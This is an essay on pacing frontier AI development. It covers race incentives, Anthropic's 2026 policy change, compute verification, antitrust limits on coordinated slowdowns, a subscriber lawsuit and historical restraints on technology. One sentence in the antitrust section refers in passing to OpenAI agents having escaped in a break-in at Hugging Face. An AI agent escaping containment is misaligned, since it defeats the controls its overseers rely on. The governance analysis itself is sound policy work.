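A leader who puts the risk of catastrophe at 5% is in a prisoner's dilemma, because racing alone has a higher expected payoff (7) than mutual restraint (6). At 10%, the leader is in an assurance game, where mutual restraint has the higher payoff. The switch comes at just under 7%, but the threshold is lower for a leader who considers catastrophe worse than −50. According to Scher and colleagues, many experts put the chance that AI will cause human extinction at around 10%.

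Reassurance matters more than punishment in an assurance game. With the payoffs in the last column, a leader should hold back if there is at least a 50% chance that the other side will too. Below that, both may race even though neither wants to. Katzke and Futerman give an example in which the United States sees a 10% risk of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build it if the United States doesn't. If American leaders consider those outcomes equally bad, they will build. An agreement that reduced the chance of China building it to below 10% would reverse the decision without making anyone more altruistic.

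*Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, goes further. It argues that superintelligence built with anything like present knowledge would kill everyone, so a government that understood this would have no reason to build it, even in secret. It concedes that a government might be reckless enough to try if it saw a 95% chance of great power and a 5% chance of extinction.

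That concession is a large one, since Trump has spoken of AI mainly as a race to win. Two governments may also face different incentives without knowing it. A leader who sincerely fears AI can't tell whether the other does, so even that leader should want inspections. Beliefs can also change during the deal. If one side's researchers told their government that they had learned to control advanced AI, its estimate of the risk might fall from 10% to 5%, and cheating would become attractive.

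### Anthropic's promise to pause

In September 2023 Anthropic promised restraint on its own by publishing its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework that required stronger safeguards for more capable models. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original commitment, which "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if the models advanced faster than the company's ability to keep them safe.

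The version that took effect on 24 February 2026 no longer contains that commitment. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) attributes the change to a "collective action problem". If one developer paused while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic said this hadn't happened yet but looked likely enough to prepare for. It also cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation in a statement to Business Insider quoted by Firstpost.

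Anthropic (2026) gave more detailed reasons in its announcement. The thresholds meant to trigger new safeguards proved ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing didn't show that the risk was high. Stronger models were available by the time laboratory studies finished. Anthropic also said that the political climate had turned against regulation, and that the most demanding safeguards might be impossible for one company. It quoted a report in which RAND, a research organisation, said that defending a model against the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies.

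The new promises depend on what competitors do. If Anthropic has, or will soon have, a highly capable model (roughly, one that could double the pace of AI progress) and no competitor is close, it will delay development until it can make a strong case that the risk of catastrophe is contained. But it will stop delaying if it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If every competitor at that level can make a strong safety case, Anthropic will match them, delaying if necessary. The July 2026 version still has a section of commitments about competitors.

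The promise to match competitors is a sensible strategy in an assurance game, but it applies only if Anthropic has "strong evidence" about all of them, and the company concedes that it will often lack the information to tell. Two developers with this policy could each keep training while waiting for evidence from the other. Neither promise covers a close race against a careless rival, when a developer would lose the most by pausing and a pause would perhaps be most useful. Anthropic clarified in April that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks that appropriate.

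In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi writes that many outsiders consider this a broken commitment, and asks why any other company should make a promise that Anthropic couldn't keep. There is some dispute about how firm the promise was. In the LessWrong discussion *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one participant recalls Anthropic employees saying more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company like Odysseus tied to the mast.

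Anthropic's reasoning about competition is sound, but it was just as sound in 2023. The company rewrote the policy before reaching the levels at which compliance would have been hardest. To do so, it needed only to consult the trust that helps oversee it and get its own board's approval. Katzke and Futerman describe a public statement as a weak commitment device because the only penalty for breaking it is lost credibility. That penalty evidently wasn't enough to hold Anthropic to its policy. A bargain with other developers would at least address Anthropic's main objection, as long as each developer could check on the others.

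### A limit that someone can measure

The parties must first agree on something inspectors can measure. Arms control has sometimes managed this. A 1987 treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but allowed the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) uses these missiles to show how nuclear inspectors rely on physical measurements that trained experts can repeat. Nobody has a comparable way to measure whether an AI model is dangerous.

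Most proposals therefore limit the amount of computation used in training, but the limits vary widely. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals, four of which set an outright ban. The thresholds for those bans range from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations, a thousandfold difference.

A developer can also get a stronger model without exceeding the limit. It can train a small model on a large one's answers, enlarge a model after training, or let a finished model calculate for longer before it replies. Ansari (2026) lists these loopholes in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* and notes that existing European rules and the American rules that Trump revoked both relied on figures that companies reported themselves. No government has an independent technical way to check those figures.

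### What inspectors could check now

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into two tasks. Inspectors must confirm that declared uses of AI chips follow the rules, and they must rule out undeclared uses in both known and hidden data centres. Recent studies largely agree that methods relying on people are ready, while most methods relying on special hardware are not.

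Inspectors could start visiting data centres immediately. Scher and Thiergart (2024) write in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that inspectors could count the chips and install cameras to make sure none left the building. Ansari also rates physical inspection as deployable now. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) treats remote video inspection as relatively established, which would reduce travel. But cameras can't show whether the chips are running a model for customers or training a banned one.

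A chip inventory is nearly as practical. Few factories make advanced AI chips, so officials could register each chip at the factory and track it to a data centre. Ansari expects such a registry to need engineering work but no new science. Software could also check a chip's location by timing its replies to servers in known places, since no signal travels faster than light. Ansari cites an estimate that such a network would cost less than $1 million over several years. Existing chips are harder to account for. The research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to their owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace much of the rest, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for.

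Checks on training are the least mature. A developer could save snapshots of a model during training, and inspectors could rerun parts of it to see whether the results matched, but the inspectors would need a computer cluster that both sides trusted not to leak secrets, and nobody has built one for this purpose. Ansari reports that software can recognise training from a data centre's power use and network traffic with 95% accuracy when the operator cooperates, but nobody has systematically tested it against an operator trying to disguise the work. Chips that count their own operations would take 18 months to 4 years to develop and another 4 years to spread widely.

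Researchers are working on equipment that could be added to existing data centres. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording a coded summary of all traffic in and out of a data centre, so that the operator can later show that its declared work accounts for the traffic. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) uses the current drawn by an Nvidia chip to look for training hidden within the ordinary work of serving customers. Its measurements came from a single chip, while frontier training uses many thousands. Baker and colleagues expect that states will be able to get around checks built into or attached to chips until there is substantial progress on such problems.

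Whistleblower programmes, by contrast, are ready to use and need little technology. A large secret project needs many engineers, any of whom might talk. Baker and colleagues warn that the method's effectiveness depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal they are. Some states have kept very large projects secret, as the Soviet Union did with its biological weapons programme.

Koopmanschap and Barten are more optimistic than Ansari about monitored data centres. They think inspectors could prevent violations there even now, because they can turn off the power if all else fails. This is probably right, but it means a total halt is much easier to verify than pacing. Inspectors can confirm from an electricity meter that a building is idle, but if the building is allowed to serve customers and not to train a frontier model, they need the tools that aren't ready.

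### Hidden data centres

A facility with 10,000 chips equivalent to Nvidia's H100 uses about 10 megawatts and needs large cooling equipment, which satellites can usually spot. A facility with 1,000 chips can use the same kind of cooling as a hospital or hotel. A facility with 100 chips fits inside a 12-metre container.

The table shows how long each facility would take to reach the lowest and highest thresholds among the proposed bans, based on Koopmanschap and Barten's judgements and the earlier assumption that each chip performs 10¹⁵ useful operations a second.

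| Chips (H100-equivalents) | Could outsiders find it? | Time to reach 10²⁴ operations | Time to reach 10²⁷ operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Very likely, though they can't rule out a concealed one | 3 hours | 4 months |
| 10,000 | Usually, unless someone hides it deliberately | 28 hours | 3 years |
| 1,000 | With difficulty | 12 days | 32 years |
| 100 | Probably not from outside | 4 months | 320 years |

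The strictest limit is by far the hardest to police. A cluster in a shipping container could break it in four months, and a government might need much longer than that to follow up a tip. Under the loosest limit, inspectors would only need to check very large facilities, but developers could lawfully build much more capable models. Scher and colleagues therefore rely on tracking every chip instead of searching for buildings.

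The 10,000-chip figure is uncertain because it rests on one analysis of satellite images, which identified every data centre in its sample above 10 megawatts but missed all four smaller ones. Intelligence agencies may do better than researchers using public images, but a state that tried to hide its data centres would make their job harder.

### Punishment and compensation

The studies contain less about what happens after someone finds a breach. Koopmanschap and Barten do not address this, and the methods for checking chip exports are designed to detect violations and leave enforcement to others. A rule on refusals to cooperate would help, and Baker and colleagues suggest treating them as evidence of a violation, as nuclear non-proliferation inspectors do.

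In the repeated game, each side punishes cheating by racing forever. That threat isn't very convincing, because racing also lowers the honest side's payoff by 4 in every period. After catching the other side cheating, the honest side would be tempted to forgive it and restart the bargain, and a side that expected this would worry less about being caught. Smaller penalties, such as cutting off chip supplies for a year, are less frightening but more believable.

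Future chips might need a licence that has to be renewed. If a country cheated, officials could refuse to renew it, and the country's chips would slow down or stop working. Ansari thinks the technology needs development and the politics are even less ready, since few governments would let a foreign authority switch off their chips. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* allows for military force and cites the American strike on Iran's nuclear programme in June 2025 as a precedent. The threat of force might deter a smaller country, but bombing China or the United States would risk the kind of catastrophe the agreement is supposed to prevent.

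Compensation can reduce the need for punishment. Suppose mutual restraint is worth only 4 to one party, perhaps because AI makes up a large part of its economy. The condition becomes δᵏ ≥ (10 − 4) / (10 − 2) = 0.75. If discovery takes four periods, that party's discount factor must be at least about 0.93 instead of 0.84. If the deal is worth 8 to its partner, the partner could pay it 2 each period, leaving both with 6. Paying in instalments also lets the partner stop the money if cheating begins.

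Scher and colleagues concede that their agreement would give up America's lead in AI and impose costs on industry and financial markets. The benefits they offer member countries would do little for a company's shareholders or for the workers building its data centres. Both groups could still use their votes and lobbyists to press a later government to leave.

### Newcomers and released models

Even if every party complies, the deal can fail because of people outside it. As algorithms improve, more countries and companies can build dangerously capable AI each year. Developers can also increasingly train models across ordinary internet connections instead of gathering their chips in one building. Startups have trained models with up to 10 billion parameters this way across several continents, Ansari reports, though frontier models are much larger.

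Openly released models are a different problem because no agreement can recall the copies. Anyone with a copy can remove its safeguards and train it further. Tracking large clusters doesn't help much, because further training takes far less computation than training a model from scratch. The draft by Scher and colleagues has a separate ban on further training above 10²³ operations, a tenth of its main limit. By the same arithmetic as before, 100 chips would reach that threshold in about 12 days.

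The parties would therefore have to stop anyone from releasing dangerous models. That means restricting what outside companies, universities and even hobbyists may publish, so the agreement would bind far more people than negotiated it.

### Why the deal gets smaller and more secret

Every extra member is another government that might cheat. If each member has a 95% chance of complying for a year, independently of the others, the chance that all of them comply is about 90% with two members and 60% with ten. Ten members also have more trouble agreeing on how to respond to a breach, or on lowering the limit when algorithms improve. But two members can't ignore everyone else, so the obvious solution is for a few governments to make the rules and many others to follow them, as in the MIRI agreement.

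Verification brings pressure for secrecy. Katzke and Futerman draw on research by Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because transparency conflicts with security. Inspectors must see enough to confirm that a state is complying, but not so much that they learn how to attack it. Katzke and Futerman expect this conflict to be manageable for superintelligence, because a project to build it would look different from ordinary commercial AI. That seems doubtful at present, because frontier companies use the same chips, buildings and researchers for both. An inspector who checked their training for violations would also see valuable trade secrets.

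Engineers may be able to reduce this conflict. Harack (2026) argues in *AI Verification* that new tools could prove compliance without exposing the secrets of states or firms. Even then, the parties might not want to publish how their checks worked. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) warns that research on verification could guide evaders, and whistleblowers need confidential channels to be safe.

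Baker and colleagues acknowledge that verification could concentrate information and power, and they suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action, which would protect the governments from one another. But if inspectors reported only to the governments, a leader could hide a breach to avoid a confrontation, or invent one as an excuse to leave, and citizens would have no way to find out. Secrecy may not make the deal last longer either, since leaders can quietly drop an agreement that few people know about, whereas ratification by a legislature can make it harder to abandon.

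## Does competition law allow AI companies to slow down together?

Even if AI companies could check on each other, a court might strike down their agreement to slow down. American competition (antitrust) law lets a developer slow down on its own, but rivals who agree to slow down together may be breaking the law. In *Coordinated Pausing* (2023), Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed an earlier form of such an agreement, in which all developers would pause some of their work if one developer's model failed a test for dangerous capabilities.

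### Two ways to judge an agreement

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, passed in 1890, forbids every contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". Almost any contract restrains trade a little, so the Supreme Court reads the act as forbidding only unreasonable restraints.

US courts condemn some agreements outright, or "per se". If competitors fix a price, divide up their customers or agree to produce less, a plaintiff doesn't have to prove that the agreement harmed competition, and the competitors can't defend themselves by showing they meant well. The Justice Department can also prosecute them, and the executives responsible can go to prison for up to ten years.

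Judges weigh most other agreements under the "rule of reason". The plaintiff has to show that the agreement harmed competition. The defendants may answer that it had benefits, such as a better product, and the plaintiff may reply that a milder restriction could have achieved the same benefits. Such cases are slow and expensive, and defendants usually win. Holland & Knight expects the choice between the two methods to decide any case about pacing.

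A delay can count as a restriction of output even if the companies sell as many subscriptions as before. Suppose three developers each charge $20 a month for a chatbot, and competition would have made them release a better model in March. If they agree to wait until September, their customers spend six months paying the same price for a worse model.

In 1969 the US Justice Department brought a competition case against the four big American carmakers, accusing them of agreeing to hold back equipment that would reduce pollution from cars. The carmakers settled without admitting to the agreement, so no court ruled on whether the delay was illegal. Their alleged delay made the public less safe, whereas AI companies say that theirs would make it safer. That difference matters morally, but it may not help the AI companies much in court.

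### The engineers' defence

The National Society of Professional Engineers had an ethical rule barring members from competing on price. A client had to choose an engineer before discussing the fee. When the Justice Department sued, the society argued that competitive bidding would lead engineers to do cheap, careless work that endangered the public.

In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court held that defendants may argue that an agreement improves competition, but not that competition itself is harmful. Congress had settled that question by passing the Sherman Act, so an industry that wanted different treatment would have to ask Congress for an exemption.

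The case for pacing is similar. Amodei thinks a race between developers leads to dangerous AI, much as the engineers thought a price war would lead to dangerous buildings. The danger from AI may be far greater, but the Court's reasoning didn't depend on how great the danger was. The Court was just as strict in *FTC v. Superior Court Trial Lawyers Association* (1990), where lawyers in Washington refused to take on more poor defendants until the city raised their pay. The lawyers said better pay would mean better representation, but the Court condemned the boycott outright.

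Developers would do better to argue that the delay is a necessary part of some useful collaboration. The Court partly accepted that kind of argument in a 1984 case about college football. Because teams can't run a league without agreeing on some rules, the Court weighed the effects of a limit on televised games instead of condemning it outright, but it still struck the limit down.

AI companies would have a harder time defending their agreement than the football teams did, because they can share safety research and still choose their own release dates. They would be slowing down to give researchers more time, which makes the delay the main purpose of the agreement. Holland & Knight thinks a court would treat companies that jointly invested in safety research and set their own timelines much more favorably than companies that promised to slow down collectively.

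### Four agreements, from safest to riskiest

Information about security threats is the safest kind for companies to share. After the break-in at Hugging Face, for example, OpenAI could have sent its rivals a technical description of how its agents had escaped. In 2014 the Justice Department and the FTC said in a joint statement that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. A legal analysis published by Mondaq notes that the statement was about technical information, such as attack signatures and defences, and not prices, output or business plans. Describing an escape would fit the spirit of the statement, but a company that added that it was therefore postponing its next model until spring would be telling competitors about its plans.

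Common testing standards are also usually lawful, and judges tend to weigh them under the rule of reason. The companies could agree on how to measure whether a model can break into computers, publish the method, and let each developer decide what to do about a bad score. But safety standards can exclude competitors. In 1980, makers of steel conduit, the tubing that protects electrical wires, packed a meeting of a fire-safety association with people who would vote against plastic conduit. They won narrowly, and the Supreme Court later refused to shield them from an antitrust suit. An AI test could shut out competitors too if the largest companies designed it so that only their own models would pass.

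Amodei's checkpoints are harder to classify. In Holland & Knight's example, a model that can exploit software flaws at a certain rate must pass particular alignment tests before its developer may continue. This rule combines a testing standard with a delay, and the law on standards wouldn't necessarily protect the delay.

Agreeing to delay releases is far riskier, because release dates are one of the main things AI companies compete on. If Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to hold back new models for six months, a court could well condemn the agreement as a plain restriction of output without hearing about the dangers of AI.

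An agreed cap on training is probably about as risky, because training is how a developer makes its next product. If carmakers agreed to limit how much steel each could buy, there would likely be fewer cars for sale, and a cap on training would probably have a similar effect on AI models. The companies could argue that they were limiting research and not anything they sold, and few courts have dealt with a cap on research.

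Companies could also face antitrust claims if an outsider passes information between them. Agri Stats, a data company, allegedly circulated detailed, recent figures on prices, sales and output among competing meat processors, and it settled an antitrust suit in May 2026. According to Kelley Drye's *McDonald's AI Pricing Lawsuit Highlights Growing Antitrust Risk* (2026), it must now sell its reports to anyone who wants them instead of sharing such figures only among competitors, and it must submit to monitoring.

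An embedded evaluator who worked at two AI companies and told each when the other planned to resume training would be doing something similar. Evaluators could reduce the risk by publishing their findings instead of reporting them privately to competitors, which would also let the public see them.

### What protection companies already have

Congress has protected some joint research since 1984 under what is now the National Cooperative Research and Production Act. Courts must judge a qualifying research venture between competitors by the rule of reason. If the partners also notify the Justice Department and the FTC within 90 days, a plaintiff who wins can recover only actual losses, instead of the triple damages available in other antitrust cases. The government publishes a notice naming the partners and describing the venture.

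AI developers could use the act to build a shared laboratory for testing agents, but not to slow down together, because it doesn't cover agreements that limit the partners' sales or their research outside the venture. The act makes a narrow exception for research limits that protect confidential information.

A company can also describe a planned collaboration to the Justice Department and ask for a business-review letter, which states whether the department currently intends to sue. The FTC gives similar advisory opinions. Either would suit a modest plan, such as a joint set of tests. But this guidance doesn't stop customers or state governments from suing, and customers of the AI companies already have. Courts may find the guidance persuasive in such cases but don't have to follow it, according to Mondaq.

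### Buist v. Anthropic

On 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei published his essay, four paying AI subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (Elon Musk's company, also known as xAI). They filed the case in a federal court in northern California, with a single claim under section 1 of the Sherman Act, and want to represent paying subscribers across the country. Levine (2026) reports in *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Sued Over Alleged AI Slowdown* that they are asking for triple damages and an order to stop the alleged coordination.

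Price-fixing cases usually depend on evidence of secret meetings or on leaked emails. These plaintiffs have no such evidence and say they don't need it, because the companies' agreement was "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". They treat Amodei's essay as the proposal and the replies by Musk, Altman and Demis Hassabis as acceptance. They cite as confirmation a 15 September statement by Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, that OpenAI had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

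The plaintiffs also use the companies' legal caution against them. Amodei asked for a narrow waiver, and two days later Altman said OpenAI didn't need to wait for an exemption. According to Stan (2026) in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, the plaintiffs take Amodei's request as proof that the companies knew they were coordinating, and Altman's remark as proof that they meant to go ahead without an exemption.

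Altman's full sentence is less damning. He said OpenAI could start "the work of providing this confidence" without an exemption or legislation, as quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*. OpenAI can let evaluators into its offices without agreeing on anything with Anthropic. Altman's statement that AI progress "should be slower than it otherwise could be" helps the plaintiffs more, but it is still an opinion and not a promise to a competitor.

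The plaintiffs allege a "quality-adjusted overcharge". They say that companies sell subscriptions partly on the promise of steady improvement, so a customer who pays the same price for slower improvement has overpaid. The damages could be fairly small. If 10 million subscribers each paid $20 a month for six months, and the delay made the service worth 5% less, they would have lost 10 million × 6 × $1 = $60 million, or $180 million after tripling. Large technology companies could afford that, so an order forbidding them to coordinate would do more to stop a slowdown.

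### Would the subscribers win?

The subscribers must first show that there was an agreement. Since *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), plaintiffs have had to allege facts that make an agreement plausible, not just that competitors behaved alike. Competitors can make an illegal agreement without signing anything, and "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier" sounds a little like one. But none of the public replies included a limit, a date or a promise to delay a model. Lehane's statement may be more useful to the plaintiffs, depending on what the companies had been working on. They were probably within the law if they were comparing ways to contain agents, but possibly not if they were comparing training schedules.

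The plaintiffs also have to show that they lost something, and they concede that the agreement hasn't affected any product yet. But they argue that it has already changed the companies' investments and release plans.

Judges want evidence for claims of this kind. Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026) describes a case in which consumers accused Google of holding back innovation through deals that made it the default search engine. Judge Rita Lin dismissed their claims because they had no evidence that better search would have been available without the deals. The AI subscribers might do better if their case lasts long enough for them to see the companies' internal plans. A schedule showing that a company had moved a finished model's release from November to May after a call with a competitor would be the sort of evidence the Google plaintiffs lacked.

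In the first procedural arguments, SpaceXAI tried to separate itself from the case and relied on arbitration, in which a private arbitrator decides a dispute instead of a court. The subscribers opposed this in October (Koenig, 2026, *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit*). On 16 November, Mathur-Ashton (2026) reported in *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action* that the judge had refused to let the company separate itself. That decision doesn't show whether the slowdown claim has merit. The court had originally scheduled its first case conference for 23 December.

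The suit looks weak on the public evidence so far, mostly because the companies haven't clearly promised each other anything. That doesn't mean pacing is safe from antitrust law. If the companies did what Amodei proposed, the next plaintiffs would have a much better case.

The subscribers' complaint, quoted in CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*, objects to competitors who "decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous". The subscribers aren't asking for faster AI, and their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, says that AI "could kill us all" if private agreements between powerful companies control its safety. They accept that each company may slow down on its own, according to Hindustan Times' *'Violates antitrust laws'*, and Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) notes that they don't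 mind the companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation. Their objection is close to what the Supreme Court told the engineers, and it is also a complaint about accountability.

### The request for an exemption

The companies seem to have asked the government for more than Amodei requested publicly. According to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, they asked both Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown.

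Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, said, "Regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging," meaning that the companies wanted to keep competitors out. David Sacks voiced the same suspicion. Stanley Woodward, then running the Justice Department's antitrust division, was friendlier. He thought existing law left enough room to cooperate on safety, alluded to the 2014 statement as a model, and said that any frontier lab with a concern "would get a meeting".

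Two officials from the Biden administration also saw no need for an exemption. Lina Khan, a former FTC chair, said that existing laws could deal with dangerous or defective products. Jonathan Kanter, who used to run the antitrust division, said that AI firms "do not need to coordinate in order to deliver safe and secure products" and that the law already permits legitimate collaboration on safety.

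Officials of both parties therefore gave much the same answer, which works well for sharing information about threats or designing tests but is less convincing for a slowdown. Telling a developer that it may slow down alone does little to reassure it if it fears losing its lead. Khan's point works best for harms that a court can compensate. A customer who gets bad financial advice from an AI product can sue, but after a catastrophe the company may be unable to pay, or there may be no survivors to sue it. These are reasons for the government to set a limit at least as much as reasons to let companies set one. If Congress capped training for everyone, the companies would be obeying the law and wouldn't need an agreement.

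### Why most competition experts prefer guidance

In November 2026 the US Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business lobby, asked a group of antitrust experts whether an agreement to slow AI for safety needed special protection. It published their answers without names in *AI & Antitrust* (2026).

Some wanted to leave competition law unchanged. One thought the major developers had already shown they have no incentive to keep AI safe, and that the government should regulate them in advance. Another suggested that a standard-setting organisation could handle safety within existing law, although fear of lawsuits might discourage some useful cooperation.

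The most common answer was that companies should get guidance but no exemption from competition law. Supporters of this view favored business-review letters, which can approve a specific plan and set limits on it. One supporter warned that industries have long adopted anticompetitive standards and called them safety measures. Another wished they had more confidence in the agencies that would write the letters.

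Experts disagreed more sharply about what a judge may weigh. One thought the ordinary rule of reason could handle the cooperation that is needed now. Another replied, in effect, that this would let agencies and courts excuse a loss of competition because it made people safer, which the engineers' case arguably forbids. If they could do that for AI safety, they might do it for any popular social goal. The second expert also preferred guidance to an exemption. At least one contributor, fearing a slippery slope, would have accepted either guidance or an exemption for explicit coordination.

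The second expert seems right about the law, which is a problem for those who rely on agency guidance. If judges can't weigh safety against competition, guidance can't change that. It can help companies stay within the law, but it can't make an illegal slowdown legal. Mondaq makes the same point about a January 2025 FTC statement on workers who organise. The agency could explain how it interpreted an existing exemption but couldn't create a new one.

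### Permission from Congress or from an agency

A group of companies that wanted to slow down together could therefore proceed on several different footings.

| Basis for cooperation | Who approves it | What it could allow | Who could still sue |
|---|---|---|---|
| No permission, but no government lawsuit | Nobody | Whatever the companies risk | Federal agencies, states and customers |
| Agency guidance or a business-review letter | Appointed officials | Cooperation that the agency already considers lawful | States and customers, and the agency if it changes its mind |
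| A notified venture under the 1984 act | Congress set the general terms | Joint research and testing | The same parties, though customers can recover only their actual losses |
| A new statutory exemption | Congress and the president | A joint slowdown, if Congress includes one | Anyone whose right to sue Congress preserves |

Only the exemption would give companies public permission to slow down together. Members of Congress would have to vote for it and defend the vote to their constituents. They could also attach terms, such as rules on who may take part in the talks, what participants may discuss and what they must publish.

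Congress did something like this on a small scale in 2015, when it exempted companies from antitrust law for sharing information about cyber threats. The exemption doesn't let them exchange prices, customer lists or future competitive plans, and Congress originally set it to expire after ten years. The 2014 statement covers some of the same ground, but two agencies issued it without a vote in Congress.

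Some of the Chamber's experts prefer guidance to legislation because agencies can change it more easily. They worry that a law passed by Congress would soon be outdated by new technology or would be shaped by short-term politics. They are probably right about a joint testing programme. But a slowdown would affect everyone who uses AI or might be harmed by it, and guidance would let officials approve one, and later drop it, with little public notice.

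Informal government approval offers even less protection. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil Co.* (1940), oil companies that had propped up the price of petrol said federal officials had known about their scheme. The Supreme Court ruled that officials couldn't give the companies immunity through tacit approval, because Congress had set a procedure for approval and the companies hadn't followed it. By the same reasoning, Trump's signature on the White House accord wouldn't protect its signatories if their regular meetings turned into talks about when to release models.

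An exemption would weaken accountability in one respect, because customers like the four subscribers could no longer sue the companies over conduct it covered. It might also be hard to undo. Congress largely exempted insurers from federal antitrust law in 1945 and didn't end the exemption for health insurers until 2021. Voters would have a better chance of reversing an exemption for AI companies if it expired after a year or two unless Congress renewed it.

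## What do past restraints on technology show?

Rulers, scientists and voters have all restricted technologies before, and both sides of the argument about AI cite these past cases as precedents. These precedents include restrictions on guns in early modern Japan, atomic energy in 1946, nuclear tests, genetic engineering, biological weapons and nuclear power. How well each compares with AI depends on whether outsiders could see the activity, how much money it made, how many parties had to agree, and whether the technology already existed when it was restricted.

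### Did Japan give up the gun?

In *Giving Up the Gun* (1979), Noel Perrin, a professor of English at Dartmouth College, wrote that Japanese gunsmiths had improved on European guns by 1575, but that the Japanese turned away from firearms after 1637 and did without them for over 200 years. Kirkus Reviews called it the one instance in history of successfully turning back the clock. Watt (1979), in *A Giant Step Back*, enjoyed the story but couldn't see how it proved Perrin's larger claim that a society can prosper without economic growth.

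The story is mostly wrong. Enomoto (2018), in an article also called *Giving Up the Gun*, summarizes what Japanese historians have found since the 1980s. In 1588 the country's ruler, Hideyoshi Toyotomi, ordered villagers to hand over their weapons, including guns. In practice the order was mainly about swords, because carrying one marked a man as a warrior. Villagers kept their guns to hunt and to protect crops from boar and deer. In one domain in 1687, they owned more than 1,000 firearms, while the lord's warriors had 200.

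The rulers did control who could make guns and how people could use them. Each domain registered its villagers' guns, and the villages decided who could be trusted with one. A village once took a gun from a man it considered selfish. Lords and villagers also had an informal understanding that neither would shoot at the other, even during an uprising. Lords kept to it partly because villagers would otherwise have stopped accepting their rule. The main exception was a revolt in 1637–8, in which both sides used guns. Afterwards a lord confiscated 324 firearms from the surviving rebels, and his successor gave them back.

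This arrangement lasted for more than two centuries and looks much more like licensing than abandonment, so it is a poor example of a country giving up a superior technology. Nobody voted for it, and it protected the status of the warrior class, although the villages had a real part in running it. It also depended on peace. Japan's rulers could let their weapons fall behind because the country had no serious foreign enemy until the American fleet arrived in 1853. A government that fears a rival's AI isn't in that position.

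### The Baruch Plan

In 1946 the United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, offered to give them up on certain conditions. Consultants led by the physicist Robert Oppenheimer had drafted the original scheme, in which a new international authority would own the world's uranium and run every dangerous plant. It would spread the plants among several countries, so that no country would have an advantage if the agreement collapsed. Plan A's proposal to put data centres within a rival's reach relies on much the same idea.

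Bernard Baruch, the financier who represented the United States in the negotiations, made the terms tougher. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, explain that his version removed the great powers' veto over punishments and began with a survey of Soviet resources. The United States would give up little in the early stages and could still withdraw. The Soviet Union also wanted the other side to take the first risk. It proposed that the United States destroy its bombs within three months of a treaty taking effect, that the veto remain, and that each country punish its own violators.

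Even Baruch's allies found him inflexible. Britain, Canada and the Netherlands expressed displeasure, and only Australia and Brazil still supported him when he demanded an immediate showdown, according to Time's *Atomic Age*. On 30 December 1946, a commission of twelve countries approved his principles by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining (Kihss 1946). But the Soviet Union could still veto the plan in the Security Council, and the Department of Energy's *International Control* describes it as a dead letter by early 1947. The United States and the Soviet Union both kept working on bombs during the talks.

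Gentler terms probably wouldn't have saved the Baruch Plan. In August 1945, Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build an atomic bomb. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* reports that Andrei Gromyko, the chief Soviet negotiator, said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would never have given it up. Zaidi and Dafoe call the plan's failure "overdetermined", meaning it had more than enough causes. They add that by mid-1946 the American government had also lost hope and was negotiating for propaganda.

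The plan also relied on a technical solution that didn't exist. Oppenheimer wrongly thought engineers could "denature" uranium fuel so that it would still run a power station but couldn't be made into a bomb. An AI agreement that depended on chip monitors nobody had tested against a determined cheat would carry a similar risk.

Public opinion helped start the negotiations and then made them harder. Domestic pressure led President Truman to commit to international control before his secretary of state had tried to get anything from Moscow in return. Yet polls in September 1945 found that about 70% of Americans didn't want to share the secret of the bomb, although 90% thought the United States couldn't keep it for long. Support for cooperation fell after newspapers reported on Soviet spies early in 1946.

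Secrecy sometimes kept even officials poorly informed. One group of military planners assumed that the air force had 196 atomic bombs, when the whole country had about seven. Secrecy about AI could likewise leave negotiators with a poor idea of what they are limiting.

Signore Galilei's blog post *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (2026) applies this history to superintelligence and suggests that partial, targeted enforcement may be much more feasible than a single monopoly over a dangerous technology. Governments took the partial approach to nuclear tests.

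### Fallout and the first moratorium

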